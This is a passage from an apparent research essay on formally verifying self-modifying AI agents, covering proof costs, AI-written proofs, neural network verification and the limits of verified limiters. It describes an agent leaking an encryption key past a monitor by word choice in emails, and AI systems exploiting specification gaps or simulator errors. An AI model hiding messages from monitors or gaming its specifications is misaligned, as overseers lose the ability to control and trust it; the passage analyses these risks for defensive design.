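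Proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size, so doubling the statement size required about four times as much proof. The quadratic curve explained between 15% and 85% of the variation in proof size, depending on the project. Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, attributes the worst fit to lemmas that unnecessarily mention large definitions. Correcting for this raises the range to between 73% and 94%. Staples and colleagues had earlier found that effort is proportional to proof size, which suggests that effort also grows with the square of statement size.

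Proof effort can grow faster than the software because most of the work goes into invariants, and every operation must preserve every invariant. A kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants needs 100 small proofs, and one with 20 of each needs 400. Adding an eleventh operation with its own invariant to the first kernel takes 21 new proofs, 11 for the new operation and 10 to show that the old operations preserve the new invariant. seL4 has more than 150 invariants, and establishing them took 80% of the effort in the larger of the proof's two stages.

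This evidence comes from lemmas in a few finished projects, all in Isabelle. Nobody has tested whether the curve continues for software a hundred times larger, and Matichuk doesn't offer it as a universal law. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state but needs a very long proof. A program with 100,000 lines of intricate code, however, would be trivial to verify if its main routine returned before using any of it.

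Dividing a program into modules can slow the growth. If verifying a specification of size S costs S², then verifying k independent modules of size S/k costs

k · (S/k)² = S²/k,

so ten modules would cut the cost to a tenth. Heiser, who gives this calculation, calls it vastly over-simplified. The modules' specifications will almost certainly add up to more than the original one, and somebody must also prove that the modules work together as intended. Contracts between components make this kind of saving possible, but only where the components really are independent. In seL4 almost everything is connected to everything else, and Heiser doubts that modularity would have made its proof cheaper.

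### What one edit costs

Rechecking old proofs by computer takes little effort, so the main work in verifying an edit is writing the new proof. Klein and colleagues recorded how much effort several kinds of change to seL4 took.

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Proof work |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | small | low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A call that combines several existing calls | one day to design and program | under 1 person-week |
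| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype's code modified, another 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

Adding reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message, changed few lines of code. But the kernel now had to create and delete permissions on the fly, which it had previously done only under careful restrictions. This broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took 17% of the original effort. The number of lines an edit touches is therefore a poor guide to how much proof work it will require.

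Verification also removes one common reason for edits, since a verified program needs no fixes for bugs that the proof rules out.

These figures give a rough estimate of the proof effort for an agent that modifies itself. If its code were like seL4's and every change meant redoing the whole proof by hand, N changes would take 11N person-years of proof work, or 1,100 person-years for 100 changes.

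With local re-proof, let q be the share of changes that cut across the whole program, a the cost of an ordinary change and b the cost of a cross-cutting one. The total is then

N · [(1 − q) · a + q · b].

If a is one person-week, b is one person-year of 46 working weeks, and q is 5%, then 100 changes take 95 person-weeks plus 5 person-years, or about 7 person-years. Starting again each time would take over 150 times as much work as local re-proof, but the five changes that take a person-year each account for about 70% of the total. If q rises to 20%, the total triples to about 22 person-years. The 5% is invented, and a self-improving agent might well exceed it, because a better way of making decisions is likely to affect everything that depends on those decisions.

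### Half a million lines in eleven days

Software can now change much faster than the seL4 team changed theirs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, making 6,502 commits (recorded sets of changes) and adding just over a million lines. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it, so he isn't a neutral source.

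The port also partly resembles self-modification. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun and has used the Rust version since June, so copies of Claude working through Claude Code rewrote a large part of the software that Claude Code runs on. But Sumner planned the work, monitored it and decided when to adopt the result, and the port did not change the model's parameters.

The port relied on tests instead of proofs. Bun's test suite makes nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux, and at least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change for mistakes. Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. In one, a line of code both checked a condition and performed a necessary update. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust omits its counterpart from the released version of a program, so the update no longer happened. A proof that the released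 program behaved like the original would have exposed this mistake, but not an off-by-one error that the port copied from the Zig code.

At one person-week of proof per commit, the port would have needed about 4,100 proof engineers for those 11 days. But most of the commits were intermediate steps, and early on none of the new code worked. A gate requires a proof only for versions that will take control, so the whole port could have counted as a single change.

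That single change would still need a proof about all of Bun, which is about 62 times as large as seL4. If the cost of proof is proportional to size, this comes to about 680 person-years:

62 · 11 ≈ 680.

If it grows with the square of size, the figure is about 42,000 person-years:

62² · 11 ≈ 42,000.

The lower figure would be right if Bun consisted of 62 independent modules, each like seL4. Both figures use the amount of code as a stand-in for the size of the specification, because nothing better is available. Sumner had a test suite to port against but no formal specification, so someone would first have had to write one.

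Rust offers a kind of proof that takes less work. Many of Bun's bugs involved using memory after the program had released it, or releasing it twice. Rust's compiler rejects such code except in blocks that the programmer marks as unsafe, which contain about 4% of Bun's Rust code. The compiler repeats the check after every edit, and nobody has to write a proof. It can do this for hundreds of thousands of lines because it checks each function separately, using only the declared types of whatever the function uses. Size is therefore a much smaller obstacle for a weak property that a program can check piece by piece than for full functional correctness. Designers of a self-modifying agent would do well to look for safety properties that can be checked piece by piece.

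### How complex would the code of a general intelligence be?

How much this proof effort matters for an artificial general intelligence depends on how much code it would have, which researchers have long disagreed about. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that intelligence comes from many different simple processes working together rather than from any single principle. If he was right, a general intelligence could be a very large program whose parts constantly interact.

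Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite lesson for programmers in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He agrees that the contents of minds are enormously complex, but argues that researchers should not build this complexity in by hand, because general methods of search and learning have repeatedly worked better once computers became fast enough. The program could then be short, with the complexity in what it learns. Language models fit this description quite well. nanoGPT, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines and trains a model like GPT-2 in roughly 600 lines of Python (plus the much larger libraries it calls), while the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million learned parameters.

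On Minsky's view, the seL4 figures are a warning, because the code would be far larger than a kernel and its parts might be just as hard to separate. Modularity would then do little to limit the quadratic growth, and every deep change would break invariants throughout the system.

On Sutton's view, the code is much easier to verify, but a proof about it establishes much less. We might prove that a training program computes every update as its specification requires and still know almost nothing about what the trained model will do. The cart has the same problem if its interpreter is correct but runs whatever program text it finds in memory. The verifier would have to prove something about the model's parameters instead, which the next section covers.

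The success of language models supports Sutton's view of where the core's complexity lies. But agents built from these models still contain much ordinary software, such as the hundreds of thousands of lines of Bun beneath Claude Code. That software also affects what an agent can do, since the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting only the program around a fixed language model. A verifier may therefore have to handle both a large, changing program and a network whose parameters nobody can interpret.

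Neither view requires a proof about the whole agent if a small fixed component can enforce the safety property. seL4 is a good example. Its designers kept the kernel small so that they could verify it. Their model lets the programs running on it do anything, whether harmless, faulty or malicious, so the proof doesn't have to change when those programs do. Together with the later proof about access control, it could protect a gate from every successor, whatever its size, but the proofs don't cover what the successor does in the world.

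### How much of the proof can AI write?

Language models have begun to take over part of the human labour counted in the person-years above. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write a program and its proof in Dafny, then revise them using the verifier's error messages. On the annotation tasks of DafnyBench, the system succeeded on 725 of 782 programs (92.7%), 6.5 percentage points above the best earlier result cited in the paper. The paper also introduces a benchmark of 250 programming-competition problems with formal specifications, on which the system did substantially better than the language model GPT-5.5 by itself. But competition problems are short and self-contained, so they don't test whether a model can manage the invariants of a large system.

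AI systems can also complete harder proofs if people have done the preparatory work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a system that puts fixed rules and checks around a coding agent based on Claude. Its main test was Iris, a library for proving things about concurrent programs that share memory, whose proofs are among the most demanding in software verification. Aria proved everything in the evaluated part of the library. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a set of safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries, which contain code that Rust's compiler can't check by itself. Aria proved every lemma in another collection, where earlier language-model provers had managed barely one in eight.

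These results are impressive, but experts had already chosen the definitions and stated the lemmas. Finding the right invariants is a large part of the work on a new system, and most of that was done before Aria started. The original proofs are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

Larger tasks, in which the agent has to make those choices itself, remain difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write both the code and the proofs for whole software projects with many modules. A convenient choice in one module can make a proof in another impossible, so the agent has to plan across the project. Ye and colleagues conclude that current agents "still fall short". *SWE-Proof* (September 2026) examines whether language models can resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs. This task is closer to self-modification, because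 a self-modifying agent would be changing existing code rather than starting afresh.

Heiser wrote in April 2025 that he didn't expect anyone to verify a system like seL4 at significantly lower cost any time soon, and he gave automated provers almost no chance of doing it. He was thinking of solvers that search for proofs by fixed methods, but in the systems of 2026, language models write proofs in the interactive tools that people use. Aria's results make his cost forecast look less certain but don't refute it, because reproving stated lemmas is only part of verifying a kernel.

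The price of machine-written proof matters as much as the success rate, and *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) studies it directly. Sumner's port cost about 16 cents for each line it added, which allows a guess at the price of proofs. At that rate, seL4's 165,000 lines of hand-written proof would cost about $27,000. A proof for Bun would cost about $1.7 million if proof size is proportional to code size, and about $100 million if it grows with the square. Lines of proof may well cost more than lines of translated code, because many attempts at a proof fail and the agent has no original to copy from. If the guess is even roughly right, a developer with enough money could get proofs that would take human experts centuries to write. The $100 million figure isn't far above the $87 million that the old rule of thumb gives for certifying seL4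 alone.

### Choosing what to prove

All of these figures apply only once somebody has written the right specification, which can be surprisingly hard even for sorting. Heiser starts with the requirements that the output has the same length as the input and is in increasing order. A function that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on for the same length would meet both. If we also require every number in the output to occur in the input, a function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. To capture what people mean by sorting, the specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists.

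An AI system that writes both the program and the proof can easily exploit such gaps, on purpose or by accident, because the wrong program is often the easiest to prove. Breen and colleagues found that verification and run-time tests measure different things about a program. Tests are therefore still useful for verified code, because they may reveal that a program that meets its specification doesn't do what anyone wanted.

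Proofs can reveal some faulty specifications. In Ye and colleagues' benchmark, an agent may prove that no program could satisfy its specification, or that the reference code is wrong, which helped them correct mistakes while preparing the tasks. For the cart, an impossible specification would be "visit every cell from 0 to 10, and never enter cell 10". But this check can't catch the first two attempts at specifying sorting, because some programs satisfy them.

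The seL4 team wrote the first draft of its abstract specification in only about four person-months. The first stage of the proof then led to some 300 changes in that specification and another 200 in a second, more detailed one. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the verification easier. The proof team discussed changes with the kernel designers, who could judge whether each one was acceptable.

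A self-modifying agent that writes its own proofs will also find some specifications awkward to prove, and somebody other than the agent has to decide whether to change them. Faster proof search does little to speed up those decisions. If one in twenty commits in the Bun port had raised a question about the specification, and one person had spent an hour settling each question, answering them all would have taken eight working weeks.

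## Can the learned parts of a general agent be verified?

To prove what a trained network will do, a verifier has to work out what its particular weights do to every input that matters.

### Bounding what a network can output

A network consists of many units. Each multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In much of the verification research, this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns a negative sum into 0 and leaves any other sum unchanged.

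Suppose a unit has inputs a and b, both between 0 and 1, and outputs max(0, 2a − b). The expression 2a − b is largest when a is 1 and b is 0, so the output is at most 2. This one calculation proves "the output is at most 2.5" for infinitely many inputs. In a larger network, the verifier computes a range for every unit in the first layer, uses those ranges as inputs to the second layer, and continues until it reaches the final output.

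These ranges can be too wide, because they ignore how values depend on each other. Suppose that two units compute u = max(0, a − b) and v = max(0, b − a), and that the network outputs u + v. Each unit can reach 1, so the ranges give an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove "at most 1.5". The verifier can then split the problem into cases:

- If a ≥ b, then v is 0, and the output is u, which is at most 1.
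- If a < b, then u is 0, and the output is v, which is at most 1.

The property holds in both cases, so it holds.

Every unit whose sum could be positive or negative may need a split like this, and n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method for such problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The networks studied in *Reluplex* had 300 ReLU units each, which could produce 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases.

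Their algorithm splits only when it has to, and in practice it could ignore many of the units. They used it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Among other things, they proved that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had worked only on very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden units.

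The number of splits also depends on how wide a range of inputs the property covers. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) call a unit stable if its sum cannot change sign anywhere in the region under study. A stable unit never needs a split. In the example above, if a is at least 0.8 and b is at most 0.2, then a − b is always positive and both units are stable. A verifier may therefore succeed on a huge network close to one input but fail on a far smaller one over a wide range of inputs.

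### The 2026 competition

Developers of verification tools have compared them at an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. Some of these problems had originally taken days to solve, and attempts at others had never finished.

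The table gives the winner's results on six of the 24 problem sets.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | gives suitable advice over a range of flight situations | 116 s | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | the certificate is valid in every state within given limits | about 90 s | 100% |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | gives the same answer for similar sentences | 20 s | 100% |
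| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | small changes to an image don't change its label | 100 s | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | same | 100 s | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | same | 20 min on average | 100% |

The second row is closest to the safety proofs for the cart. Among other things, the tools had to check that a system never leaves a region once it has entered it, which makes the region an inductive invariant. The problems included both the controller and a model of the system it controls, and they covered the whole region of interest. But each state consisted of only two to six numbers.

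VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but each of its 18 problems concerned a single image with changes to some or all of its pixels. The percentages also depend on which problems the organisers received. For the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks, the proposers removed problems that a simple method could solve.

A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. This may be a real advance, but the proposers had removed the problems for which they could find a violation, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably have received full marks. The proposers warn that this version may not expose unsound tools.

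A gate that relies on such a tool must be able to trust its verdicts. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect, though some of these were only missing or invalid counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues would like to require a checkable proof with every positive verdict, so that the gate wouldn't have to trust the verifier. Some tools already produce such proofs, which can be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents algorithms that remove unneeded steps from finished proofs, the best of which shortened proofs by 37% to 82% on average.

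Frontier language models are much larger than any of these networks. Their developers rarely publish exact sizes, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, roughly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16, and Kimi K2, an openly available model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. The vision transformers in the table are a better comparison because language models are transformers too, and GPT-3 is more than two million times as large as they are. The proposers had simplified those two networks, giving them only two or three layers, to make them easier to verify.

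A safety property of a language model would also have to cover far more than inputs similar to a single example. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. One problem set used classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The best classifier labelled 85% of the test images correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers get well over 90% right. Another labelled 84% correctly, and for 66% of the images the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and would stay the same under tiny changes to the image. With larger permitted changes, these figures fell to 57% labelled correctly and 35% proven.

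### When training changes the weights

A learning agent's weights keep changing, and each change may invalidate the previous proof. Suppose training raises the weight of 2 in the first example to 3. The upper bound becomes 3, so the proof that the output is at most 2.5 fails. It should fail, because the output actually reaches 3 when a is 1 and b is 0.

The designers could instead have proved the property for every weight from 1.8 to 2.4. The output is then at most 2.4, so the property still holds after any training that keeps the weight in this range. A weight of 2.45 would also be safe, but it would need a new proof.

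*NNV3* (2026) describes a verification tool that includes ModelStar, a method of this type. ModelStar verifies a network for whole ranges of weights at once, so far in two common types of layer. The ranges can't be very wide in a deep network, because the uncertainty multiplies from layer to layer. If a signal passes through ten units in a row and each weight can be anything from 0.8 to 1.2, the result can be up to 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times the original signal.

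The weights must also stay inside the verified range. The code can clip them after each update, as it does with the cart's table entries. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) instead calculates ranges in advance. For a given set of training data, these ranges contain the weights at every training step, even if up to k of the examples had been different. Verifying the network for all weights in the final ranges would cover every one of these training runs. This could suit a company that retrains a model on slightly revised data, but when an agent learns from experience, most of its data isn't available in advance.

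*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) gives developers a way to prove that a model differs from a trusted original only within an agreed limit, such as the total size of the change, without revealing the weights. The proof can be short if the change has a simple structure. For arbitrary changes, the paper shows that the resources required must grow with the number of parameters. Such a proof is useful for safety only if every model within the limit is safe. Scrivens tried to show this for GPT-2 but had to rely on an estimated constant.

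If the weights leave the verified range, the verifier may be able to reuse part of its earlier work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, which starts verifying the new network with the case splits that were useful for the old one. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch, and up to 43 times as fast. On ACAS Xu, it was 3.8 times as fast on average. These savings are useful, but if each additional unstable unit doubles the work, a 2.4-fold speed-up offsets only one more unit, and a 43-fold speed-up offsets about five.

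*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that reuses work between related questions about the same network. The method records impossible combinations of active and inactive units and skips them when checking a narrower version of the question. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. The records hold for one set of weights, so they don't automatically carry over to a retrained network.

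Das and colleagues study another form of reuse, the proof template. A template is a set of ranges for the values at a middle layer, with a proof that the remaining layers produce an acceptable output from any values in those ranges. If the values for a new question fall within the ranges, the verifier can stop at that layer. In a seven-layer network with a template after layer 2, a match saves five sevenths of the work. But if only 20% of the questions match, verification is less than 1.2 times as fast overall, even before counting the time to create and check the templates.

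Das and colleagues found that the benefit of templates varied widely with the network, the data and the training method, and that templates sometimes slowed the verifier down. Their tool predicts whether templates will help and where to put them. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as an earlier way of using templates.

Templates have mainly helped answer related questions about one network, or about a copy of it with rounded weights. In principle, they could also work as contracts between layers. If training changes only the layers before the template, the proof about the later layers still holds, and the verifier only has to show that the new early layers produce values inside the template. Changing the later layers would invalidate that proof.

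### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

The methods so far treat a network as arithmetic and don't use an explanation of how it solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by using such an explanation. They proved lower bounds on how often one-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list do so correctly.

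A proof that uses no explanation of how the network works has to run it on every list. With 64 possible numbers and four numbers per list, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists. If we know that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most, the proof can check facts about small groups of numbers instead of whole lists. Even checking every group of three would take only 64³, or 262,144, cases, however long the lists are.

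Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding leads to shorter proofs. They could also use the proofs to judge explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose and cites two later papers that use it.

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identified is "compounding structureless errors". An explanation leaves small parts of the network's behaviour unexplained, and a proof has to assume that they all push the output in the worst direction. If there are 1,000 such parts and each can change a score by up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a total error of 10. If their signs were random and independent, the total would typically be about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with a typical case. That could make the bounds useful for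 larger networks, but the proof would no longer rule out a rare disaster. A proof that a network is right 99% of the time would not rule one out either.

More recent work attempts similar things with real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about how a model processes one input and tries to prove them for a set of similar inputs. Its experiments include BERT-tiny, a model with about 4 million parameters, and short sets of paraphrased sentences. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces parts of a transformer with simpler versions and bounds how far the result can differ from the original. Let εᵢ be the error that the replacement of block i introduces, and let Lⱼ be the most by which block j can magnify a difference in its input. With the blocks numbered from 0, the total error is at most

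ε₀ · L₁L₂L₃… + ε₁ · L₂L₃… + ε₂ · L₃… + …

This theorem has a machine-checked proof in Lean. But if each of 22 blocks could double a difference, an error in the first block could grow by a factor of 2²¹, or about two million. For TinyLlama, a small language model, *BlockCert* measures the errors on sample prompts and explicitly claims no formal guarantee for all inputs.

### Properties that nobody can write down

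A verifier fast enough for a frontier model would still need a property to check. In the competition, a property sets limits on the inputs and states inequalities about the outputs, for example that the score for "stop sign" stays the highest. Most research has focused on robustness, meaning that small changes to the input should not change the answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, notes this about work on images, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about transformers. Robustness is easy to write as a formula.

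No accepted formula over inputs and outputs expresses "the agent does not deceive." Forbidding false statements would require a definition of truth that covers every sentence the agent might write. It would also forbid honest mistakes while allowing the agent to mislead people by leaving out an important fact. Forbidding statements that the agent believes to be false is closer to what people mean by not deceiving, but beliefs are neither inputs nor outputs. Verification would require identifying which internal values represent the agent's beliefs, and further training could change which values those are. Forbidding anything that gives the listener a false belief would require a formal model of the listener.

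*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* aims to set a rigorous upper bound on the probability of rare unsafe behaviour, rather than prove that it never happens. Such a bound is easier to achieve than certainty, but someone still has to define which behaviour is unsafe.

Some narrow properties are easy to state. If the cart reports its position, the designers can require the reported number to equal the stored one. The competition's sentence classifier comes from safeNLP, a problem set that includes a similar kind of property for language. In part of it, the classifier has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. The proposers generated many rewordings of each question, used a language model to convert each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contains all the lists.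 The property requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the box.

α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these problems, which also included a set of medical questions, and found violations in 662 of them. Such a violation may be harmless, because many points in the box don't correspond to any sentence. A proof is also weaker than it looks, because a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The language model that converts the sentences into numbers is not part of what the tools verified.

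The designers could instead train a second network to recognise deception and use it as the specification. The competition's new format for properties can already describe several networks in one property. But the theorem would then show only that the second network never classifies the model as deceptive, which would also be true of a model whose deception it always missed.

### Verifying a limiter instead

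The main alternative to verifying the network is to verify a small component that limits its actions, such as a shield. Further training can't invalidate this proof because it doesn't depend on the network's weights.

A limiter can prevent harm that isn't visible in any single action if it can observe and store everything the harm depends on. Suppose an agent may pay bills of up to $1,000. A limiter that checks each payment separately would let it pay out $1,000 a thousand times. The designers can add a running total and refuse any payment that would take it above $5,000 in a day. "Today's total is at most $5,000" is then an inductive invariant, and proving it is as easy as proving that the cart stays out of cell 10.

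Preventing an agent from leaking information is much harder. Suppose the agent knows a 256-bit encryption key and answers ordinary emails. It could end each email with "Thanks" for a 0 and "Thank you" for a 1, and an accomplice could read the whole key from 256 emails. Each email is harmless, and the limiter cannot distinguish the whole sequence from a harmless one, because an agent without the key might have sent exactly the same emails. Detecting the leak requires checking whether a different key would have led to different emails.

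This requirement compares several possible runs, and no single run violates it, so it is a hyperproperty rather than a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. A limiter can monitor only the run that happens, so it has to enforce something stricter, such as a ban on all outgoing messages after the agent has read the key. It is often better to restrict the agent's inputs. If a verified operating-system kernel never lets the key reach the neural network, the network can't reveal it, whatever its weights are. The agent could still use the key indirectly, by having a separate program encrypt a message.

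Neither approach works when the agent needs the dangerous information for its job, or when the harm comes from what its words mean. In Banerjee and colleagues' airline task, code could check whether each action complied with company policy, but no simple code can check whether the agent misled a customer into giving up a refund. The limiter would have to understand the conversation, so it would probably be another large network. The safeNLP proposal includes using small verified classifiers as filters for larger systems, but each proof covers only the box around known sentences.

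Designers can give up some of an agent's abilities to make harm easier to recognise. An airline agent could choose from a list of approved sentences, and a limiter could check that each one matches the customer's booking. An approved list is less practical for an agent that designs medicines, because such an agent is useful only if it proposes molecules that nobody has approved yet. A limiter could stop it from ordering ingredients or running laboratory machines without permission, but whoever gives permission would still have to judge whether the molecule is safe, perhaps relying mainly on the agent's own explanation.

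## What does a correct proof leave open?

Suppose a wheel has slipped and the cart is at cell 8, while its program still stores the position as 7. The table gives a step of +2. The program computes 7 + 2 = 9, which is within the limit, and the cart rolls from cell 8 into the drop. The proof is still valid, since the *stored* position never exceeded 9, but the slip has made false its assumption that the stored position matches the real one.

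The designers could allow for slips by having the proof assume that the real position is at most one cell ahead of the stored one. If the cap starts at cell 7 and limits the step to 8 minus the stored position, the stored position never exceeds 8, so the real one never exceeds 9. But slips add up, and a second one would break this assumption too. The cart could correct its record by going back to the wall and pushing against it until both positions are 0. The proof would then assume at most one slip between visits to the wall. Analyzing the code can't confirm this assumption, so somebody has to test the wheels.

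The proof takes as given the model of the hardware and the environment, which includes the wheels. It also takes as given the specification, which would let the cart run over somebody standing on cell 5, and the tools that check the proof and compile the program.

### Protocols that broke despite their proofs

Cryptographers have written security proofs for decades, and attackers have had good reason to look for what those proofs left out. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 standard, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, researchers proved that this exchange keeps the key secret. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, showed that an attacker could still read some of the traffic.

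The attacker blocks the phone's final message, so the access point sends the third message again. The phone then installs the same key again, which resets the counter that makes each packet's encryption different. Packets that share a key and a counter value reveal enough for the attacker to decipher them. The key stays secret, so the attack doesn't contradict the theorem. The proof's model had no step in which a device installs a key, so it couldn't represent a device installing the same key twice. The fault was in the standard, so even devices that followed it were vulnerable.

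Security proofs for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, had treated each packet as arriving in one piece. But SSH encrypts the length of each packet along with the contents, so the receiver has to decrypt the first block to find out how many more bytes to wait for. In *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson sent a captured block as the start of a new packet, then added bytes a few at a time until the receiver reported an error. The number of bytes they had added revealed part of the secret text. The attack rarely succeeded (about one attempt in 262,000 recovered 32 bits), but the proofs had appeared to rule it out.

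Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify some guarantees of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica. The agents found no new flaws. When the researchers ran the system on old versions of Signal with known flaws, it identified them and could not complete the proof. This is good evidence that the specification was strong enough to rule out known mistakes. However, the proof covers only parts of the protocol, not the app that runs it.

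### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched systematically for such failures in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. They spent more than eight months reading code, comparing the systems and running tests. One of their tools made the network and the file system misbehave in ways that real ones can, for example by delivering a packet twice.

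They found 16 bugs, which fall into the same three groups as the cart's assumptions.

| What the proof took as given | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How the operating system, network and libraries behave | 11 | A server erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| The specification | 2 | Verification still succeeded after the researchers disabled the code that stops a request from running twice |
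| The verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, the tool reported that the program was correct |

IronFleet's developers didn't consider the second example a bug. They had known that the specification didn't guarantee that each request would run exactly once, and their definition of correctness didn't require it. Users who expected that guarantee would still have been wrong to rely on the proof for it.

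In the third example, the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs worked correctly, but a script around it read the first line of the output, found no errors listed there, and stopped before the line reporting a crash. IronFleet's package also contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash, so a developer could have "verified" a program that asserted something false. A gate that relies on a proof checker to approve code changes therefore has to reject any change for which the checker doesn't explicitly report success.

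In another case, Verdi crashed in code generated from its verified part. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory. The proof assumed unlimited memory, an assumption that is harmless in a short test but riskier for an agent that may run for years.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, despite looking specifically for them. One year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, and three verified prototypes are a small sample. Still, the pattern suggests that the proofs prevented protocol bugs and that the remaining risk lay at the boundaries of what had been proved. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had none of the 11 bugs in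 the first row.

Their explanation is that a verified component fails only if the code contains an error and the specification or the verifier contains another error that hides that exact one. This coincidence is unlikely when people write code in good faith.

### Why learning and self-modification widen the gap

An error in a successor is much more likely to be one that the specification fails to rule out when a program searches for code that passes verification. The search may find such a successor without the agent intending it, just as it may find a flaw in the proof checker.

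The model of the environment also becomes less accurate as the agent changes. Suppose the designers tested the cart's wheels at steps of up to two cells. The cart then proposes a successor with a largest step of +3 and a cap that starts at cell 7. The proof succeeds and the gate accepts the successor, but at the higher speed the wheels skid, which they never did in the tests. The gate checked the new code against a model of the wheels based on those slower tests, and the proof could not reveal that the model no longer applied.

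In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and they recommend assuming that this will happen. They give the example of human drivers, who may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A million safe miles in testing would then be poor evidence that the next million will be safe.

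Optimisation can also select a plan that looks best only because the model is wrong. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues describe a case from the 1990s in which Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design a braking system for landing aircraft. Some evolved systems braked so hard that the simulator could not store the force and recorded it as zero. These systems received excellent scores, although the real force would have wrecked the aircraft.

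An error in an agent's model can become far more dangerous as the agent gets better at planning, even if the model and the proof stay the same. As a rough calculation, suppose the model wrongly rates one plan in 1,000 as safe, and these plans look faster than the others because the model leaves out the obstacle that would slow them down. An agent that picks a plan at random makes a fatal choice 0.1% of the time. An agent that compares 5,000 plans and picks the one that looks fastest makes a fatal choice over 99% of the time, because the 5,000 almost always include at least one of these plans.

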